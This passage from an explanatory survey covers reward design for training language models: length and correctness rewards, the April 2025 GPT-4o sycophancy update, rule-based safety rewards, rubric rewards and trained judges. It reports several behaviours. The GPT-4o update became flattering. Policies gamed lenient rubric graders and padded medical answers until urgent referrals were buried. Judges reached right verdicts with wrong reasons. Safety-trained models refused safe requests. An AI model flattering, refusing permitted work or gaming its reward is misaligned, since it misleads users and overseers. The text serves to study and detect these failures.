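Liu and colleagues had found much the same in experiments that combined a reward for correctness with one for staying within 4,000 tokens. With both GRPO and GDPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached nearly the maximum length score within about 100 updates, while its correctness dropped. GDPO then recovered more of the lost correctness than GRPO did. With a 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, so months before Li's paper, they tried rewarding responses for staying within the limit only when the answer was correct. The table shows the effect on the 2024 AIME exam.

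| Training of the 7B model | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length paid only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length paid only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the combination of GDPO and conditional credit beat the untrained model. Conditional credit sets the priority, while GDPO's normalising keeps the distinctions between answers. Ichihara and colleagues say that their equal weighting suits only objectives of equal importance, and suggest unequal weights for cases like safety and style.

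### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a similar failure in a public product. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

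Unlike the mathematics experiments, this case involved real people's preferences. But users may give a thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them, so the added score was probably a flawed measure of quality, and the case doesn't purely show accurate scores combining badly. Giving that score a small weight might have been harmless, or might only have delayed the problem.

OpenAI's account is good evidence of what the company changed and then observed, since nobody outside could know this, but it is weaker evidence of the cause. OpenAI changed several things at once and published neither the weight it gave each reward nor a comparison with a model trained without the user ratings. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings, from how they were combined with the other rewards, or from something else in the update.

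## Checklists and passage-level scores for open-ended answers

Annotators can mark the faulty passages in a long answer and name each fault, so their feedback covers both the answer's parts and its qualities. A cheaper option is to have a model grade the answer against a list of criteria for that prompt. Researchers have tried both methods on tasks where no program can check the whole answer, such as medical advice, safety refusals and general writing.

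### Marking each fault where it occurs

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, combined passage-level scoring with separate scores for different qualities. The study used T5-large as its policy, which was small and already old at the time, so it is now mainly of historical interest. However, it is still one of the few direct comparisons with ordinary preference training.

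The policy wrote answers of several sentences to factual questions, using supplied passages. Annotators marked three kinds of fault, each at its own scale:

- irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, for each part of a sentence
- false or unverifiable facts, for each sentence
- missing information, for the whole answer

Wu and colleagues trained a reward model for each kind. The relevance and factuality models give +1 to a passage without the fault and −1 to a passage with it, and the completeness model scores the whole answer. The policy receives each score at the last token of the passage it covers:

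reward at a token = Σ_k w_k × (score from model k, if one of its passages ends there) − β × log(p_policy / p_initial)

The weights w were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness, and the last term is the usual penalty for drift. In the paper's example, someone asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The first sentence of the answer, that it takes longer, is relevant but false, so it scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The next sentence, that water boils at a lower temperature there, is relevant and correct, so it scores 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8.

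The same annotators also compared pairs of whole answers. Detailed marking and whole-answer comparison each took about 6 minutes and cost $1.65 per question. On 200 test questions, annotators preferred the policy trained on detailed marks 30.5% of the time and the preference-trained policy 24.5% of the time, and the rest were ties. This difference, 61 wins to 49, could easily be due to chance.

The evidence on particular faults is better. The policy trained on detailed marks gave the more complete answer in 19.5% of cases and the less complete one in 9.5%, and it made fewer relevance and factual errors. Preference training also reduced false statements, but it made the policy write more irrelevant or repetitive passages than before. The detailed marks were also easier to learn. The completeness model correctly predicted annotators' comparisons 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the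 overall preference model.

This comparison changed both the location and the kind of feedback. A second experiment, on reducing toxic text from GPT-2, changed only the location. One policy received a toxicity classifier's score for the whole text, and another received the change in that score after each sentence. These changes add up to the whole-text score, apart from a constant, so both policies were trained on the same objective and neither could increase its reward by adding harmless sentences. Toxicity, measured as the highest score among four samples, fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with whole-text scores and to 0.081 with sentence scores.

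Wu and colleagues also varied the weight on relevance. The table gives the reward models' own ratings of the resulting answers.

| Weight on relevance | Length | Passages rated relevant | Sentences rated factual | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 24% shorter | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | Baseline | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 11% longer | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 |

A relevance model that penalises background information leads to shorter answers that draw less on the passages and contain more errors. When the researchers removed the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of the passages, which raised its completeness score sharply. Without the factuality model, the policy answered directly and invented facts.

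### Yes-or-no rules for refusals

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for scoring an answer item by item. To use one as a reward, developers write the criteria, have a language model grade the answer on each one, and combine the grades into a number. OpenAI applied this to safety in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). Human labels had caused problems there because, for example, some annotators favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries.

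DeepMind's Sparrow had already scored rules separately, but with human labels. Mu and colleagues instead wrote short statements such as "Response contains a short apology", along with rules for which statements should be true of a good answer. A request for criminal advice calls for a brief, non-judgmental refusal, and a harmless question calls for help. The grader answers yes or no to each statement, and its probability of "yes" becomes the grade p_i:

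total reward = helpfulness score + Σ_i w_i × p_i

To fit the weights, the researchers had a model write good and bad answers to each prompt and ranked them by the rules. They then minimised max(0, 1 + R_worse − R_better) over pairs of answers, where R is the total reward. This loss is zero when the better answer's reward is at least 1 higher. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions.

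Members of the team then judged answers without knowing which model had written them. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

| Training data | Avoided unsafe content | Answered safe requests | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

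The lead over helpfulness-only training is too small to mean much by itself. But on a separate set of unsafe prompts from real users, a moderation model passed 95.9% of the rule-trained model's answers and only 73.7% of the helpfulness-only model's. The model trained on human safety labels did slightly better, at 99.0%, but refused many more safe requests.

That weakness is partly due to how the researchers collected the human data. A first version of the human-trained model refused every safe request in the evaluation, because too few of its training examples were unnecessary refusals with low ratings. The researchers corrected the data before the comparison above, but a better-balanced set might have narrowed the gap further.

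The method also depends on a capable grader. The largest model graded the statements correctly 93.6% of the time and the smallest 43.8%, and policies trained with weaker graders refused more safe requests. Mu and colleagues expect rules to be harder to define for subjective tasks such as writing a good essay, and suggest leaving qualities like overall coherence to a preference model.

### A checklist for every prompt

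A fixed set of rules suits refusals because the same faults recur, but a useful checklist for a medical question has to name the facts that question calls for. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. The models worked from reference answers and labelled each criterion *essential*, *important*, *optional* or *pitfall*, where a pitfall is a common mistake to avoid.

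GPT-4o mini then judged the policy's answers in one of two ways. In *explicit aggregation*, it marks each criterion c_j as met (1) or not (0), and a formula combines the marks:

reward = Σ_j w_j × c_j / Σ_j w_j

The weights were 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives one rating from 1 to 10.

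A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with implicit aggregation scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a test with criteria written by physicians, than one trained on plain 1-to-10 ratings. It scored up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Both gains are relative. Another experiment with HealthBench prompts separated the effect of the checklist from that of the reference answer.

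| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written checklist, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written checklist, with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written checklist | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by nearly 8 points, and turning that answer into a checklist added about 4 more. The 31% gain therefore overstates what a checklist adds when a good reference answer exists. GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and the main evaluation, so the HealthBench scores couldn't show whether the policy had learned to exploit that judge. The GPQA gain isn't subject to this problem because the questions have known answers.

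### A failed essential item inside a good total

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a six-week-old baby with a temperature of 38.5 °C, and the rubric has four items. Answer A is long and friendly but never says to seek care. Answer B says only to take the baby to a doctor at once.

| Item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: says to seek medical care immediately | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
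| Important: explains how to check the temperature properly | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Optional: reassures the parent | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Pitfall: avoids recommending aspirin | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2.9 | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 |

Under the instructions for writing Gunjal's medical rubrics, an answer without an essential item is invalid. Yet A, which lacks one, scores 0.66, the same as B, and meeting one more optional item would put A ahead of B. As with other weighted sums, the policy can make up for missing a hard criterion by meeting several easy ones.

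### Graders that give undeserved credit

Graders can also mark criteria incorrectly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared possible graders with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones, and most of its errors gave undeserved credit. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model, agreed on about 92% of criteria in both fields.

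The researchers trained policies against each grader. Every 25 updates, they looked at the criteria the grader had newly credited and measured how many all three panel members rejected.

| Grader in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Random grading errors could raise these shares even if the policy learned no tricks, because they make up more of the new credit once real improvement stops. But random errors would not keep raising the total score, and GPT-4o mini's scores kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with GPT-4o mini peaked at update 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

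The errors fell into three groups of similar size. For example, if a criterion requires a drug and its dose, a lenient grader may accept the drug alone, assume a dose that isn't in the answer, or accept a related drug. GPT-OSS-120B made these kinds of errors about a seventh as often.

Running three frontier models as a panel is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a stopping signal in the policy itself. The policy writes answers while it can see the rubric, and the researchers then measure how probable those answers are when it sees only the prompt:

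gap = average per token of log p(answer | prompt) − log p(answer | prompt and rubric)

A gap near zero means the policy already writes much as it would if it were given the rubric. In all four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 updates of the panel's highest score. The training grader's own score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it did not indicate when the panel's score had peaked.

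### Answers written to the checklist

Better grading doesn't help with faults that the rubric doesn't cover. Even when GPT-OSS-120B was the training grader, judges preferred the trained policy's answers if they could see the rubric and the untrained policy's if they couldn't. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger failure in medical advice. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a weighted sum of criteria and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. *Coverage* is the score on each prompt's own criteria. *Appropriateness* is the score on held-out criteria from physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Both scores came from a model rather than clinicians.

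| Policy | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

With the weighted sum, answers became four times as long. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the policy wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text. Cutting the answers by 42% left appropriateness unchanged, so length wasn't the whole problem.

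The researchers could see the incentive before training. In the untrained model's answers, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Their fix sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and an answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care. In the feverish baby example, the essential item and the pitfall could form one group with a weight of 1.9, and the other two items a second group with a weight of 1.0. Answer A then scores 0.34, and answer B still scores 0.66.

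Grouping raised appropriateness by 10.8 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and by 16.3 points, from 29.5 to 45.8, for the 8-billion-parameter model. For the smaller model, this recovered 38% of the drop caused by the weighted sum. The simpler method of having the grader score the whole checklist at once recovered nearly 40%, so grouping has no clear advantage on this measure.

Fine-tuning on example answers from the same dataset, without reinforcement learning, did better still. It matched the grouped method's coverage and scored higher on appropriateness than the untrained model, although scores on medical and science exams fell by 5 to 6 points. For medical advice from this model, imitating good answers was therefore safer than training against a rubric.

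The damage varied by domain. When the two judges compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model in medicine but the rubric-trained one in dialogue and, almost unanimously, in writing. They disagreed on science. Weighted rubrics may do the most harm where one decision matters more than the rest of the answer, as it often does in medicine.

Other repairs change the rubric. The method in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria at each update, so the policy trains on a varying list. This may reduce overfitting to the rubric, but it can't add missing criteria. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes revising and reweighting criteria during training in response to the policy's errors, while *RubricArmor* (2026) argues for repairing the rubric before training starts.

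### Judges that are right for the wrong reasons

A model that judges preferences can write out its reasons before giving a verdict, much as a generative process reward model critiques a mathematical solution. Training normally rewards only the verdict. Since there are two answers to choose from, a judge with no valid reason will still be right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that judges often chose the preferred answer but gave a flawed critique, whereas models rarely reached a right answer on MATH-500 through invalid reasoning.

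Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured this mismatch and trained judges to reduce it, which amounts to process supervision of the grader. They started with expert comparisons that included written explanations and covered general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate reasons. Another model matched these one to one with the judge's reasons, so a single vague reason couldn't count several times. *Rationale consistency* is the average share of the human reasons that the judge also gives when limited to a fixed number of reasons, such as five.

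In one example, a user wanted advertisements of under 100 characters for something called "Tips". The experts preferred answer B because A omitted the name, exceeded the limit and used hashtags, though they noted that B left out a required idea. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. o3's explanation included three of the experts' four points, while o3-mini's included none and instead cited B's emoji and a heading that labeled the advertisements as under 100 characters.

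Across 19 models, the best scored only around 0.4. A judge can notice a real fault that the experts didn't mention, so this score doesn't mean that 60% of their reasons were wrong. The measure is more useful for comparing judges, and it distinguished o3 from o3-mini, whose verdicts were about equally accurate. Wang, Liu and colleagues call the mismatch "deceptive alignment", but that term usually refers to a model that hides its aims during training, and nothing in these experiments suggests deception.

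To train better judges, they multiplied two scores:

reward = rationale score × verdict score

The verdict score is 1 if the judge chooses the answer that people preferred and 0 otherwise. The rationale score depends on how many human reasons the judge gives and how early it lists them. If people gave four reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match theirs, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If its second and third reasons match instead, the score is (1/2 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.29.

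| Measure | Before training | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, mixed tasks | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Training judges on verdicts alone improved their verdicts but made their reasons worse. Fan's result, in which a mathematics verifier learned to find wrong steps from verdicts alone, may therefore not carry over to open-ended answers. Rewarding the reasons improved them greatly on the kinds of task used in training, but on creative writing they were hardly better than the untrained judge's.

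The verdicts improved as well. For a 30-billion-parameter judge, accuracy rose from 84.9% with verdict-only training to 87.1% on RM-Bench, which tests for bias towards style, and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench, which tests harder judgments. A policy trained against the new judge scored 69.1% on a creative writing benchmark, compared with 62.0% for one trained against the verdict-only judge, even though the judge's reasons had barely improved on creative writing. On difficult general prompts the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error. Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute the gain in creative writing to implicit constraints in the prompts, such as required elements and strict word limits. They argue that a judge trained only on verdicts is easier to game on such prompts, while rewarding the reasons encourages more careful judgment.

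Rewarding the reasons without the verdict failed because judges learned to list good reasons and then give verdicts that contradicted them. The method also needs expert explanations, which are expensive to collect. Wang, Liu and colleagues advise against having models write these explanations, since even the best models give only about 40% of the reasons that people do.
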